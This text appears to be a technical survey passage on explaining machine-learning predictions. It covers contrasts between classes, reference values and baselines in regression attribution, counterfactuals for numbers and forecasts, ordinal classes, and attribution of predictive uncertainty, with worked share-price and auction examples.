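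Unlike one-versus-rest values, the composition holds all the contrasts between classes in one object. The logarithm of the ratio of two of its parts is the Shapley value for the contrast between those classes. For volume, one such value is log(0.245 / 0.665) = −1. Partial sums also remain valid distributions, whereas adding up separate Shapley values for the log-odds of each class gives intermediate probabilities that may not sum to one.

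Noé and colleagues demonstrate the method on the Iris dataset, using a classifier that assigns each flower to one of three species by the length and width of its petals and sepals. For one *versicolor* flower, the arrow for petal width had a length of 1.27 and the arrow for petal length 1.02, while the arrows for the two sepal measurements were shorter than 0.4. The two petal arrows pointed in almost the same direction, towards *versicolor*.

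They also infer that petal length did not contribute to the probability of a third species, *virginica*, because the arrow for petal length was almost perpendicular to that species' direction. This inference is not valid in general, because a perpendicular arrow means only that the class's probability kept the same ratio to the geometric mean of all the class probabilities. In the share example, the arrow for volume is exactly perpendicular to the direction of up, because the centred logit of up did not move, but the probability of up fell by nine points.

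The demonstrations are small, as the researchers acknowledge, and their estimation algorithm assumes that the input features are independent of each other.

### Many classes and the choice of foil

None of these methods solves the basic problem that more classes mean more numbers to interpret. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) notes that with *k* classes each SHAP value becomes a list of *k* numbers. For a model with 50 input features and 1,000 classes, SHAP therefore produces 50,000 scores for a single prediction. The number of possible contrasts is even larger, since 27 professions form 351 pairs and 1,000 classes form 499,500. Only 26 and 999 of these, respectively, are independent, and the rest can be calculated from them. For example, the contrast between up and down is the sum of the contrasts between up and flat and between flat and down. However,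 a reader cannot do such sums by eye.

*From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) advises against adding up an input feature's absolute scores over all the classes into one number, because the sum doesn't show which classes the feature favoured. In the share example, volume would receive 0.09 + 0.33 + 0.24 = 0.66, and a feature that favoured "up" as much as volume favoured "flat" could receive the same total. The sum can still be used to choose which input features to examine more closely.

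Grouping the classes also saves effort. In a test with ten handwritten digits, Noé and colleagues arranged the classes in a tree, so that each coordinate compared one group with another, such as the digit 1 with 7 and 8. A clustering algorithm built the tree from the model's predictions. They warn that a grouping that seems natural may be irrelevant to the model. For example, whether a digit is odd or even is unrelated to its shape. Even with 12 classes, Zhang and colleagues had to spread the curves for each input feature over three panels to keep them legible.

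For most readers, one well-chosen contrast is more useful than a complete set. The methods above choose it in different ways, often without highlighting the choice. The weighted contrast uses the model's own probabilities, so the foil is mostly the runner-up. In the plots of infant deaths, the analyst chose "alive" because it was the normal outcome. To investigate a mistake, Jacovi and colleagues use the correct label as the foil. They found that an explanation without a stated foil usually agreed with one of the contrastive explanations, most often the one against the correct label, and they suspect that such explanations have an implicit foil. If so, it may differ from the foil the reader has in mind.

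The person who has to act may care about a different alternative from the model's runner-up. Someone who already owns the share may care much more about whether it goes up or down tomorrow than about whether it stays flat or rises slightly. For that person the relevant score for heavy volume is +1, the contrast between up and down, even though flat is the most likely outcome and the contrast with flat is −1. A trader who pays a fee on every purchase needs the contrast with flat, because the fee makes a flat day a loss. An explanation system can use the runner-up as the default comparison, but it has no information about which of these two people is using it.

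## Explaining a predicted number

Explaining a predicted number requires comparing it with something, even though there are no other classes to compare it with. A forecast return of +0.4% is high compared with zero but low compared with yesterday's forecast of +0.9%, and an input feature that explains the first difference may be irrelevant to the second.

Letzgus and colleagues warn against using classification methods unchanged because many of them assume a reference value of zero, sometimes without the user knowing it. Their claims about units and reference values are mostly correct, but the advice is too broad, since some standard methods already work with other reference values.

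### Units and conservation

People mostly use a classifier's attributions to rank input features or colour a heat map. When a model predicts a price or an energy, the scores can have the same unit as the prediction, so their size matters too. Letzgus and colleagues suggest that such scores could help set prices or predict how much energy moves from one part of a system to another. These uses require conservation, so they prefer Shapley values, integrated gradients and LRP to methods that only measure sensitivity or select the relevant features.

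Conservation does not guarantee that the amounts are right. As Letzgus and colleagues admit, any method's scores can be rescaled until they add up, but the results are unlikely to be the true contributions. Even a correct Shapley value is an average, so it can differ from the effect of any single change. In the share formula, yesterday's return received 0.375 percentage points, but without it the forecast would have been 0.45 points lower, because volume was heavy.

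Letzgus and colleagues also recommend predicting in the original unit. Rescaling the target for training does no harm if one reverses it afterwards, but a non-linear transformation changes what the attributions mean. Suppose a model predicts the logarithm of a house price, with attributions of 0.10 for size and 0.08 for location. Exponentiating these gives factors of 1.105 and 1.083, whose product is 1.197, so the predicted price is 19.7% above the reference. There is no unique way to divide that increase between size and location in dollars, because the dollar effect of each factor depends on which is applied first. For returns and many prices, however, users want percentages anyway, so the advice seems too strict in those cases.

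### The auction example

Letzgus and colleagues show why the reference value matters by imagining an auction in which the highest bid sets the price. One bidder offers 1,100 and the other 900, so the model's output is 1,100.

Both bidders deserve credit when the price is compared with zero. The Shapley values here treat an absent bidder as a bid of zero. If the first bidder arrives first, that bid adds 1,100 and the second bid adds nothing. If the second bidder arrives first, that bid adds 900 and the first bidder's bid then adds 200. Averaging over the two orders gives the first bidder 650 and the second 450.

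Now suppose that the seller values the item at 1,000 and will not sell for less. The question becomes why the price is 1,100 and not 1,000. Only the first bidder is willing to pay more than 1,000, so that bidder should receive the whole difference of 100 and the other should receive nothing. (Asking only whether the price exceeds 1,000 would make this a classification problem, but the answer would not include the amount.)

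The obvious solution is to subtract 1,000 from the model's output and explain what remains. But Shapley values depend only on differences between outputs, and the constant cancels:

( f(S ∪ {i}) − 1,000 ) − ( f(S) − 1,000 ) = f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)

The bidders still receive 650 and 450. Integrated gradients do not change either, because the gradient of a constant is zero. In LRP, the subtraction changes only the bias of the last layer, which the method does not attribute to the inputs, so their scores stay essentially the same.

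Adjusting the scores afterwards doesn't work either. Scaling them to total 100 gives 59 and 41, which credits a bidder who would not have bought the item. Subtracting 500 from each gives 150 and −50, which penalises a bid that did not lower the price.

**Clipping** replaces the output with max(0, f(x) − 1,000), so that every price below 1,000 counts as no gain. The first bidder alone produces a gain of 100, the second alone produces none, and both together produce 100. The Shapley values are 100 and 0, as they should be. However, clipping works only if the reference value lies between the output at the baseline input and the prediction, so it could not explain why the item sold for 1,100 rather than 1,300.

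Clipping also removes all differences below the reference value. Letzgus and colleagues consider this a smaller source of bias than a badly chosen baseline input, but it can be severe. Suppose a valuation model adds 900 for a house's size and 200 for its location. Together they exceed the reference value of 1,000 by 100, but neither exceeds it alone, so after clipping each is credited with 50, although size added more than four times as much as location.

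One can also look for a new **root point**, an input for which the model's output equals the reference value, and use it as the baseline. Two bids of 1,000 form a root point and give the desired scores of 100 and 0. But bids of 0 and 1,000 also produce a price of 1,000, and with this baseline the scores are 150 and −50. The second score is negative because the second bidder sets the price in the baseline, and their actual bid is only 900. Averaging over many root points makes the result depend less on any one of them, but takes more computation.

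| Calculation | First bidder | Second bidder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline bids of 0 and 0 | 650 | 450 | 1,100 |
| The same, with 1,000 subtracted from the output | 650 | 450 | 1,100 |
| Original scores scaled to the gap | 59 | 41 | 100 |
| 500 subtracted from each original score | 150 | −50 | 100 |
| Output clipped at 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Baseline bids of 1,000 and 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
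| Baseline bids of 0 and 1,000 | 150 | −50 | 100 |

The last five rows all conserve the difference of 100, so conservation cannot decide between them.

### Retraining and restructuring the network

LRP has no baseline input for the user to adjust. It relies on the network's internal activations, which may not separate the small effects near the reference value from the large ones that produce most of the output. Letzgus and colleagues propose two ways to change the network.

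The first method retrains the network to predict f(x) − ỹ, where ỹ is the reference value, on examples whose outputs lie in a relevant range. The last layer's bias has to stay fixed, because otherwise training might simply shift it by ỹ and leave everything else unchanged. The second method restructures the last layers, without any training, so that the network outputs exactly f(x) − ỹ.

The auction shows how restructuring works. A network can compute the higher of two bids as

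price = ½(x₁ + x₂)⁺ + ½(x₁ − x₂)⁺ + ½(x₂ − x₁)⁺

where ⁺ sets negative values to zero. The three neurons have activations of 2,000, 200 and 0. The first neuron measures the general level of the bids and contributes 1,000 of the 1,100, while the second, which measures how far the first bid exceeds the other, contributes only 100.

Restructuring caps all activations at a common level, chosen so that the weighted sum of the capped values equals the gap. Here the cap is 100, since ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 + 0 = 100. The two active neurons now contribute 50 each, so the difference between the bids counts for much more in the explanation. The part of each activation above the cap becomes its reference. Letzgus and colleagues then replace each shifted neuron with three ordinary ones, which LRP can process.

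This procedure assumes that large activations represent coarse effects and small ones represent fine distinctions, which may not be true. A wide network can spread one large effect over many small activations. Letzgus and colleagues suspect that this is why restructuring had a greater advantage in networks with only 20 hidden neurons. The method also requires a particular arrangement of the last two layers, and a model with several outputs must be restructured separately for each one.

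To test both approaches, Letzgus and colleagues used five datasets with at most 13 input features, few enough to calculate exact Shapley values. Three were synthetic, and the other two concerned Boston house prices and the progression of diabetes. They trained a network with 256 hidden neurons on each dataset and compared its LRP scores with Shapley values after clipping. They scaled the error so that random scores with the correct total would have an error of 1.

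Compared with scaling the original scores, restructuring reduced the error by 22% on average and retraining reduced it by 17%. The improvement varied a good deal. On the Boston data, retraining reduced the error by only 3%, and restructuring had an error of 0.61 at the highest reference value. The lowest error for restructuring was 0.12, on one of the synthetic datasets. Subtracting an equal amount from each score was often much worse than random.

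These numbers measure agreement with clipped Shapley values, which can be misleading, as the house example shows. The test also left out every prediction below the reference value. The results are fair evidence that both methods improve on scaling, but weaker evidence that their explanations are correct.

In a larger demonstration, Letzgus and colleagues restructured a network that estimates age from photographs. For a 96-year-old, the whole face contributed to the difference from a reference age of 10, while the area around the eyes contributed most to the difference from 80. The comparison with 80 is more informative, since almost anything in the picture distinguishes a very old person from a child.

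One model predicts the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms. With a reference value of zero, the explanation attributed much of the energy to the individual atoms. Retraining the model with the average energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds as the reference made the bonds stand out more clearly. In a sample molecule, the stronger bonds had high scores, as a chemist would expect.

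However, when Letzgus and colleagues stretched one bond in a test molecule, the original model predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one predicted 2.46. The two models' average errors on ordinary molecules were almost equal, at 0.017 and 0.015. An explanation of the retrained model may therefore not apply to the original. Letzgus and colleagues warn that retraining can introduce a reliance on spurious clues, or hide one that the original model had. Retraining also requires suitable data and must be repeated for every reference value.

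### Reference values and baseline inputs

A reference value is an output, such as a price of 1,000, whereas a baseline input is a complete set of input values, such as two bids. Choosing a baseline input also determines the reference value, because the model gives only one output for each input. But different baseline inputs can have the same reference value, as the two root points in the auction show.

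A climate study shows how much the baseline input can matter. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a small network on simulated temperature maps with 10,512 grid cells each. The network takes one year's map and predicts the global mean temperature that results from outside influences such as greenhouse gases, excluding natural fluctuations such as El Niño. It predicted 15.4°C for a simulated map of 2022, and the researchers explained this prediction relative to four baseline inputs.

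| Baseline input | Prediction for the baseline | Total to explain | Where the main scores lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A map of zeros | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Mostly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

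The map of zeros is a common default, but with it the scores explain why the Earth is warmer than freezing. The tropics and subtropics score high because of the heat stored there. The Himalayas hardly stand out, although they are among the most important regions when the baseline is the nineteenth century. The far north and south score low even though they warm a great deal, and Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that natural variation makes these regions poor predictors.

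The researchers used both integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks. With the same baseline input, the two methods gave almost identical results, perhaps because the network was so simple. The choice of baseline mattered far more than the choice of method. If an analyst had given the two methods different baselines, the methods would have seemed to disagree.

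### When standard methods are enough

Mamalakis and colleagues did not have to modify either method to explain the prediction relative to four reference values. Letzgus and colleagues themselves say that Shapley values apply to any function, and in their auction example ordinary Shapley values give the right answer if the baseline is two bids of 1,000. The main argument against a separate set of methods for regression is that Shapley values and integrated gradients accept any model with a single numerical output, although integrated gradients also requires that output to have a gradient.

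The same applies to averaging over several root points. SHAP already measures from the average prediction for a set of examples that the user can choose. To explain why the model values a house at 1,200 rather than 1,000, the user could choose houses that the model values at about 1,000. The explanation still depends on which houses the user chooses, but no new algorithm is needed.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, agree that many methods from classification carry over mathematically. They distinguish methods with an explicit baseline, which the user chooses, from methods with an implicit one. Integrated gradients and SHAP have explicit baselines, while LRP has an implicit baseline of zero. A zero baseline can be harmless if the modeller has standardised the inputs, because zero is then the average of each input feature and the explanation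 compares the prediction with the one for average conditions. With raw inputs, zero may be a state that never occurs, as it was in their tests on the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of chaotic motion.

The interpretation can still go wrong. Averaging every input feature may produce an impossible combination, and SHAP creates more unrealistic inputs when it mixes values from different examples. One common variant of LRP passes on only positive contributions, which is useful for finding the evidence for a class. But in a weather forecast, it would ignore whatever lowers the predicted temperature. Adding up absolute scores over several outputs also discards their direction. Higgs and colleagues consider this more serious in regression, because people want to know whether an input raised or lowered the prediction.

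SHAP with a well-chosen baseline is probably enough for a model with a few dozen input features and plenty of comparable examples. Restructuring is more useful for large networks without a suitable baseline input. Integrated gradients also work on large networks, but they cover only one line through the space of possible inputs, and Letzgus and colleagues object that this may miss some of the model's behavior.

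### Counterfactual explanations for numbers

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different output. For a classifier that rejects a loan application, this is the smallest change that would make it accept. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that regression is less straightforward because there is no class boundary to cross. The user has to name a target value or range.

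Without a target, the explanation can be trivial. In the share formula, raising volume from 1.5 to 1.503 times its normal level changes the forecast from 0.400% to 0.401%, which is too small a difference to be informative. If the target is 0.55%, raising volume to twice its normal level, raising yesterday's return to 1.33%, or cutting volatility to 0.5% would each reach it. Which of these is the smallest change depends on how one compares a percentage with a multiple of normal volume. A target can also be out of reach. For example, lowering volatility alone cannot raise the forecast above 0.60%, because volatility cannot be negative.

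A simple way to set a target is to accept any output outside a band around the prediction. *ComplAI* (2022) defines the band as a multiple of the standard deviation of the quantity that the model predicts. In its example, the model values a house at $10,000, and any value below $9,000 or above $11,000 counts as a counterfactual. The user can also ask for only higher or only lower values.

Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*, object that such thresholds are brittle. A slightly higher threshold may rule out a nearby input that just missed it and force the search to one much farther away, and there is no way to know in advance which threshold is better. They replace the threshold with a smooth score for every possible output *y*. If the user wants an increase of about *w*, the score is

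ρ(y) = z² e^(−z²), with z = (y − prediction) / w

for outputs above the prediction, and zero for the rest. The score peaks at 0.37 when the increase is exactly *w*. It falls to 0.19 at half that increase and to 0.07 at twice it, so near misses still count for something and large overshoots count for little. The user still has to choose *w*, but a small change in *w* no longer turns an acceptable output into an unacceptable one.

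Spooner and colleagues search for the best input using Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical approximation of the model from a few trial inputs and uses it to choose the next input to try. This method doesn't require gradients, so it also works for models made of decision trees.

Spooner and colleagues tested the method on a model of New York taxi journeys, starting from a one-passenger trip of 0.41 kilometres on a Monday morning. To increase the predicted duration by 20%, the method found that the trip had to be 2.16 kilometres longer, or 1.12 kilometres longer if it also took place two days later in the week. For a 10% increase, it proposed making the trip 0.31 kilometres shorter. This result is counterintuitive but reveals something useful about the model, and Spooner and colleagues suggest that traffic or location might explain it. When the target was to double the duration,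 the best result was a 58% increase, and an exhaustive search confirmed that no permitted change could reach the target.

Another approach generates a realistic example for which the model predicts a chosen value. Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space*, train a network to compress each input into a code that contains no information about the predicted value. A second network rebuilds the input from this code and any value the user chooses. Zhao and colleagues then run the original model on the rebuilt input to check that its prediction is within a set tolerance of the chosen value.

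The method reached the target in 89.5% of cases on used-car prices, compared with 59% to 71% for three other methods. On house prices, it reached the target in 91.2% of cases, compared with 68% to 85% for the others. Two of the other methods were designed for classification, so Zhao and colleagues had to divide the prices into 20 classes to use them, which may have put those two methods at a disadvantage. The new method usually changed many input features at once. Zhao and colleagues also let it change any feature, including a car's age, so some of its suggestions would be useless to a seller.

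### Counterfactuals for forecasts

A forecast of several steps needs a target for each step. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Miliou and colleagues, 2023) presents ForecastCF, a method in which the user sets a lower and an upper bound for every future step. The algorithm starts with the actual past values and adjusts them by gradient descent, ignoring forecast steps already within their bounds. It stops when the whole forecast is within the bounds or after a maximum number of rounds. Its objective has no penalty for changing the past values, so the result stays close to the original only because the search starts there and stops early.

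Wang and colleagues tested ForecastCF with four forecasting models. On monthly financial series, it brought 83% to 88% of the forecast steps within their bounds. Two simple alternatives, shifting the whole series and substituting a similar one from the training data, achieved at most 65%. On the share prices of S&P 500 companies, the figures were 56% to 93% for ForecastCF and at most 34% for the alternatives.

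Those bounds started at the median of each input series, so every series had a target close to its own level. Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026) argue in *ConTex* that this hides how hard it is to reach a particular outcome. They instead set the same targets for all series, using flat or rising bands drawn from the range of the model's forecasts. ForecastCF did much worse with these targets. On daily cash-machine withdrawals, it brought only 32% to 62% of the steps within bounds, compared with more than 99% in the original study, although the forecasting models also differed.

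ConTex trains one network to generate changes for any series and any target. One part of the network selects which past steps to change, and another sets how much to change them. In its developers' tests, ConTex met the bounds more often than ForecastCF in all 16 combinations of dataset and forecasting model. Once trained, it takes about 0.007 seconds per series, whereas ForecastCF took 32 to 108 seconds in the developers' timing test.

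ConTex did only slightly better than retrieving a real past series whose forecast fits the target. It put 91% of the steps within bounds on average, compared with 89% for retrieval. This test favours retrieval, because Voets and colleagues made the easiest targets wide enough for many existing series to meet them. Retrieved series are real, whereas ConTex has no explicit check that its altered past is plausible. But ConTex usually leaves many more of the past values unchanged than retrieval does.

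All these methods rewrite the history of the series itself, which nobody can do in practice. Kinjo (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, changes outside influences instead, such as the advertising that affects a product's sales. The method looks for values of these variables that minimise

Σₜ wₜ (target − prediction)² + λ × (distance from the actual values)

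where the weights wₜ determine which time steps matter most. A larger λ keeps the advertising closer to what the company really did, but the predicted sales may then miss the target by more. The user can restrict the search to variables under the company's control, leaving out the weather, for example. Kinjo applies the method to periods that have already passed, because the actual values of the outside variables are not yet available for the future. A retailer could use it to ask how much advertising would have kept last quarter's sales on target. Someone who trades a few shares can't change the market's returns, volume or volatility, so for that person a counterfactual is only a way to examine the model.

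## Ordered classes and predicted distributions

The classes down, flat and up have an order, but an explanation of one class does not reflect that order. Suppose that on a typical day the share model gives them probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. Low volume would move 20 percentage points from up to flat, while a fall yesterday would move 20 points from up to down. Both input features score −0.20 for up, although low volume makes flat the most likely class and a fall yesterday makes down the most likely.

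The table adds a third input feature, high volatility, which moves ten points from flat to each of the other classes. The last three columns show the scores for three possible targets of explanation. The expected class value is the average of −1 for down, 0 for flat and 1 for up, weighted by the class probabilities.

| Input feature | New probabilities of down, flat, up | Score for up | Score for "flat or up" | Score for expected class value |
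|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low volume | 20%, 50%, 30% | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| A fall yesterday | 40%, 30%, 30% | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| High volatility | 30%, 10%, 60% | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

Softmax classifiers also ignore the order of the classes during training, because the usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct class. *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* (Thuy, Loginova and Benoit, 2025) gives the example of a model that estimates which school grade an exam question suits. If the right answer is grade 3, the loss penalizes predicting grade 5 no more than predicting grade 4. Shapley compositions, the method of Noé and colleagues, do not account for order either, because swapping the labels "down" and "flat" would change nothing except the labels.

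### Explaining ordered classes

The expected class value is the easiest fix because it is a single number, which any attribution method can explain. It correctly scores yesterday's fall as twice as bad as low volume. But it assumes that the classes are equally spaced, which Thuy and colleagues consider rare in practice. For the share model, replacing −1, 0 and 1 with the average return in each class would avoid this assumption and give the scores a unit. High volatility still scores about zero, because the extra chance of a gain offsets the extra chance of a loss.

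Explaining each threshold separately avoids this. Three ordered classes have two thresholds, which correspond to the probability that the outcome will be better than down and the probability that it will be better than flat. High volatility scores −0.10 on the first and +0.10 on the second, so it makes both down and up more likely. The expected class value equals the sum of the two probabilities minus 1, so each input feature's threshold scores add up to its score for the expected value, as the table shows.

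The single-score models mentioned earlier have the order built in. One of them is the ordered logit model from econometrics, which has a score *s* and increasing cut-offs μ:

P(class k) = F(μₖ − s) − F(μₖ₋₁ − s), where F(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

With cut-offs at −1 and 1 and a score *s* of 0.5, the probabilities are 18% for down, 44% for flat and 38% for up. If heavy buying adds 1 to the score, they become 8%, 30% and 62%. The log-odds of exceeding a cut-off are *s* − μₖ, so they rise by exactly 1 at both cut-offs. One attribution of *s* therefore explains every cut-off. *Cumulative link models for deep ordinal classification* (Vargas, Gutiérrez and Hervás-Martínez, 2019) puts this kind of output on a deep image network, so the score can be a complicated function of the input.

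A network can also learn a separate yes-or-no answer for each threshold. *Ordinal-ResLogit* (2022) phrases the question as "is yₙ greater than rₖ?", where rₖ is the *k*-th class. Independent answers can contradict each other. If "flat or up" had a probability of 50% and "up" had 60%, flat would have a probability of −10%. The CORAL method prevents this by giving all the thresholds the same weights but separate biases. On the log-odds scale, the attributions are then identical for every threshold, as in the ordered logit model.

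*Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities* (2021) introduces CORN, which avoids sharing weights across thresholds because doing so may make a network less expressive. CORN estimates the probability of passing each threshold given that the outcome has passed the one below. It multiplies these estimates to get the overall probability of passing each threshold, so the probability for a higher threshold can't exceed that for a lower one. Without shared weights, each threshold can also have its own explanation.

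In the earlier example of heavy volume, the share model's probability of down fell from 33% to 9% and that of up fell from 33% to 24%. A single-score model cannot represent this, because anything that lowers the probability of down must raise that of up. Its explanations would look simpler partly because it cannot represent such effects. This restriction need not make predictions worse. When Thuy and colleagues trained the language model BERT to estimate the difficulty of exam questions, their ordered-logit version did considerably better than the alternatives on complex tasks.

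A single score can also hide how an effect varies. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2019) object in *Explainable Ordinal Factorization Model* that most ordinal models give each attribute one constant coefficient. In credit scoring, for instance, an extra thousand dollars of income may matter much more for a poor applicant than for a rich one. Their model replaces the coefficient with a curve made of straight segments.

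### Cutting a number into bins

Many people instead turn a number into classes. They train a classifier to predict whether the price is above 1,000, or divide returns into down, flat and up, and then apply a standard method to the class. The resulting scores refer to a probability or a logit, so they are no longer in the number's original unit. The explanation also loses the distance from the boundary, so returns of +0.3% and +5% both count as up.

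Letzgus and colleagues show the second problem with three functions that exceed 1,000 for exactly the same inputs: the price itself, the price squared and divided by 1,000, and 1,000 + tanh(price − 1,000), which levels off at 1,001. When the price is 1,100, they equal 1,100, 1,210 and 1,001. A classifier only has to get the boundary right, so it could use any of them, and its attributions may contain little information about the actual price.

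The explanation also depends on where the analyst puts the edge of the "up" bin. In the formula for the share's return, yesterday's return contributed 0.375 percentage points to a forecast of +0.40%, volume contributed 0.075 and volatility contributed −0.10. Suppose the output is 1 if the forecast exceeds the edge and 0 otherwise. With the same quiet day as the baseline input, the Shapley values are as follows.

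| Edge of the "up" bin | Class | Yesterday's return | Volume | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20% | Up | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30% | Up | 0.83 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 0.38% | Up | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.45% | Not up | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.33 |

The market and the forecast are the same in every row. With an edge of 0.20%, yesterday's return is enough by itself to lift the forecast above the edge, so it gets all the credit. With an edge of 0.38%, the forecast exceeds the edge only if volume is heavy too, so the return and volume share the credit equally. Volatility lowers the forecast by 0.10 points in every row but scores zero in two of them. A classifier that outputs probabilities would change less abruptly, but its explanations would still depend on the edge.

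Finer bins reduce the rounding, and the forecasting model Chronos uses 4,096 of them. However, people rarely want an explanation of the probability of one narrow bin. A threshold is worth explaining if it has a meaning outside the model, such as a trading fee of 0.30%, below which any gain becomes a loss. Even then, it's better to predict a whole distribution and calculate the probability of exceeding the fee from it, because the same model can then be used for any other fee.

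### Quantiles and the CRPS

A quantile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies. If a model predicts that tomorrow's return follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5%, the 5% quantile is −2.07%, so the predicted chance of a worse return is 5%. Suppose high volatility doubles the standard deviation to 3% and does not change the mean. Since nothing else changes, the score for volatility is the difference between the two forecasts.

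| Quantity explained | Normal volatility | High volatility | Score for volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0 |
| Variance (in squared percent) | 2.25 | 9.00 | +6.75 |
| 5% quantile | −2.07% | −4.53% | −2.47 points |
| 95% quantile | +2.87% | +5.33% | +2.47 points |
| Probability of losing more than 2% | 5.5% | 21.2% | +15.7 points |
| Probability of a rise | 60.5% | 55.3% | −5.2 points |

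Volatility has an attribution score of zero for the predicted mean, but it has nearly quadrupled the predicted risk of a large loss. The two quantiles move in opposite directions, so the user must specify which one an effect refers to. An input feature that shifts the whole distribution moves both quantiles equally, so subtracting one from the other isolates the effect on the spread.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares a forecast's cumulative distribution F with the actual outcome *y*:

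CRPS = ∫ ( F(z) − 1{z ≥ y} )² dz

where F(z) is the predicted probability of a value up to *z*, and the second term jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. Suppose a forecast gives returns of −1% and +1% equal chances, and the return is +1%. Between −1 and +1, F is 0.5 and the second term is 0. The CRPS is 0.5² × 2 = 0.5 percentage points. A forecast that gives −3% and +3% equal chances has the same mean but scores 0.5² × 4 + 0.5² × 2 = 1.5. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

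Thuy and colleagues use a version of the CRPS for ordered classes that sums the squared gaps over the thresholds instead of integrating. If the share rises, the forecast after low volume scores 0.2² + 0.7² = 0.53 and the one after yesterday's fall scores 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65. The second forecast scores worse because it put more weight on down, whereas the usual classification loss is the same for both. Thuy and colleagues also weight rare classes more heavily, so that a model can't score well by predicting only the common ones well. One could attribute the CRPS to the input features, but this would explain the forecast's error rather than the forecast itself, and only after the outcome is known.

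### Attributing entropy

Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, explain a forecast's uncertainty before the outcome is known. Since ordinary Shapley values give no credit to an input feature that affects only the spread, Watson and colleagues replace the prediction with its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, and a coin that always lands on heads has an entropy of zero. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the entropy is

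H = ½ log(2πeσ²)

The mean does not appear in the formula, so an input feature that affects only the mean scores zero. Doubling the standard deviation always adds 0.69 to the entropy. In the version Watson and colleagues use in their experiments, the Shapley values add up to the entropy of this forecast minus the average entropy over all cases. A positive score therefore means that the input feature makes this forecast less certain than usual.

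Watson and colleagues created data in which five input features controlled the variance of the outcome and five others controlled its mean. They trained one model to predict the outcome and a second to predict the logarithm of the first model's squared errors. Each model's Shapley values clustered around zero for the five features that did not affect its target. When they deleted half of the data at random, the uncertainty scores still ranked the relevant features above the others more often than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.682, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the method can distinguish features that affect the mean from those that affect the variance, but in real data the two groups are rarely so separate. The second model also learns from the first one's errors, so if the first model misses a pattern in the mean, the second may treat the resulting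 errors as noise.

*Large-scale Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application in Revenue Forecast of SMEs* (2020) describes a simpler option for models made of decision trees. Its model forecasts the revenue of small firms with one set of trees for the mean and another for the variance. Counting how often the variance trees use an input feature shows whether that feature affects uncertainty in general, but not whether it raised or lowered the uncertainty for a particular firm.

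### Disagreement within an ensemble

A forecast can be uncertain because the outcome is noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has seen too few similar cases (epistemic uncertainty). Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data. Researchers commonly estimate it by training several networks and measuring the variance of their predictions.

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, attribute this variance by explaining each network separately and calculating the covariance of the explanations. Suppose one network attributes 0.5 points of forecast return to yesterday's return and 0.1 to volume, while another attributes 0.1 and 0.3. Their forecasts are 0.6% and 0.4%, with a variance of 0.01. The scores for yesterday's return have a variance of 0.04, those for volume have a variance of 0.01, and their covariance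 is −0.02. Counting the covariance twice, once for each order of the pair, gives

0.04 + 0.01 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.01

so the method conserves the total. The networks disagree about both input features, but the disagreements partly cancel. This cancellation is a second-order effect, because it belongs to the pair and not to either input feature alone.

Most users want one score per input feature, and there are two ways to get it. The first is to keep only the variances, here 0.04 and 0.01. These no longer add up to the total, and they can never show that an input feature reduced the disagreement. The second is to add each input feature's covariances to its variance. This gives 0.02 and −0.01, which add up to the total and so restore conservation.

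Bley and colleagues compared the options on seven regression datasets with a perturbation test. They replaced the top-ranked input features first and measured how quickly the ensemble's variance fell, where a lower score is better. The average score was 0.269 for LRP with variances only, 0.284 with covariances included, 0.288 for LRP applied directly to the ensemble's variance, and 0.303 for sampled Shapley values. The advantage is consistent but small, and sampled Shapley values did best on one dataset. Using variances alone gave the best average, even though the method is promoted for capturing interactions. Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions become unreliable as the test moves away from the original input.

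A test is more convincing when the cause of the uncertainty is known. Bley and colleagues removed every picture with eyeglasses from a set of face photographs, trained an ensemble on the rest, and then applied it to photographs of people wearing eyeglasses. The method attributed much of the uncertainty to the eyeglasses, and much less after they trained the ensemble further on the removed pictures.

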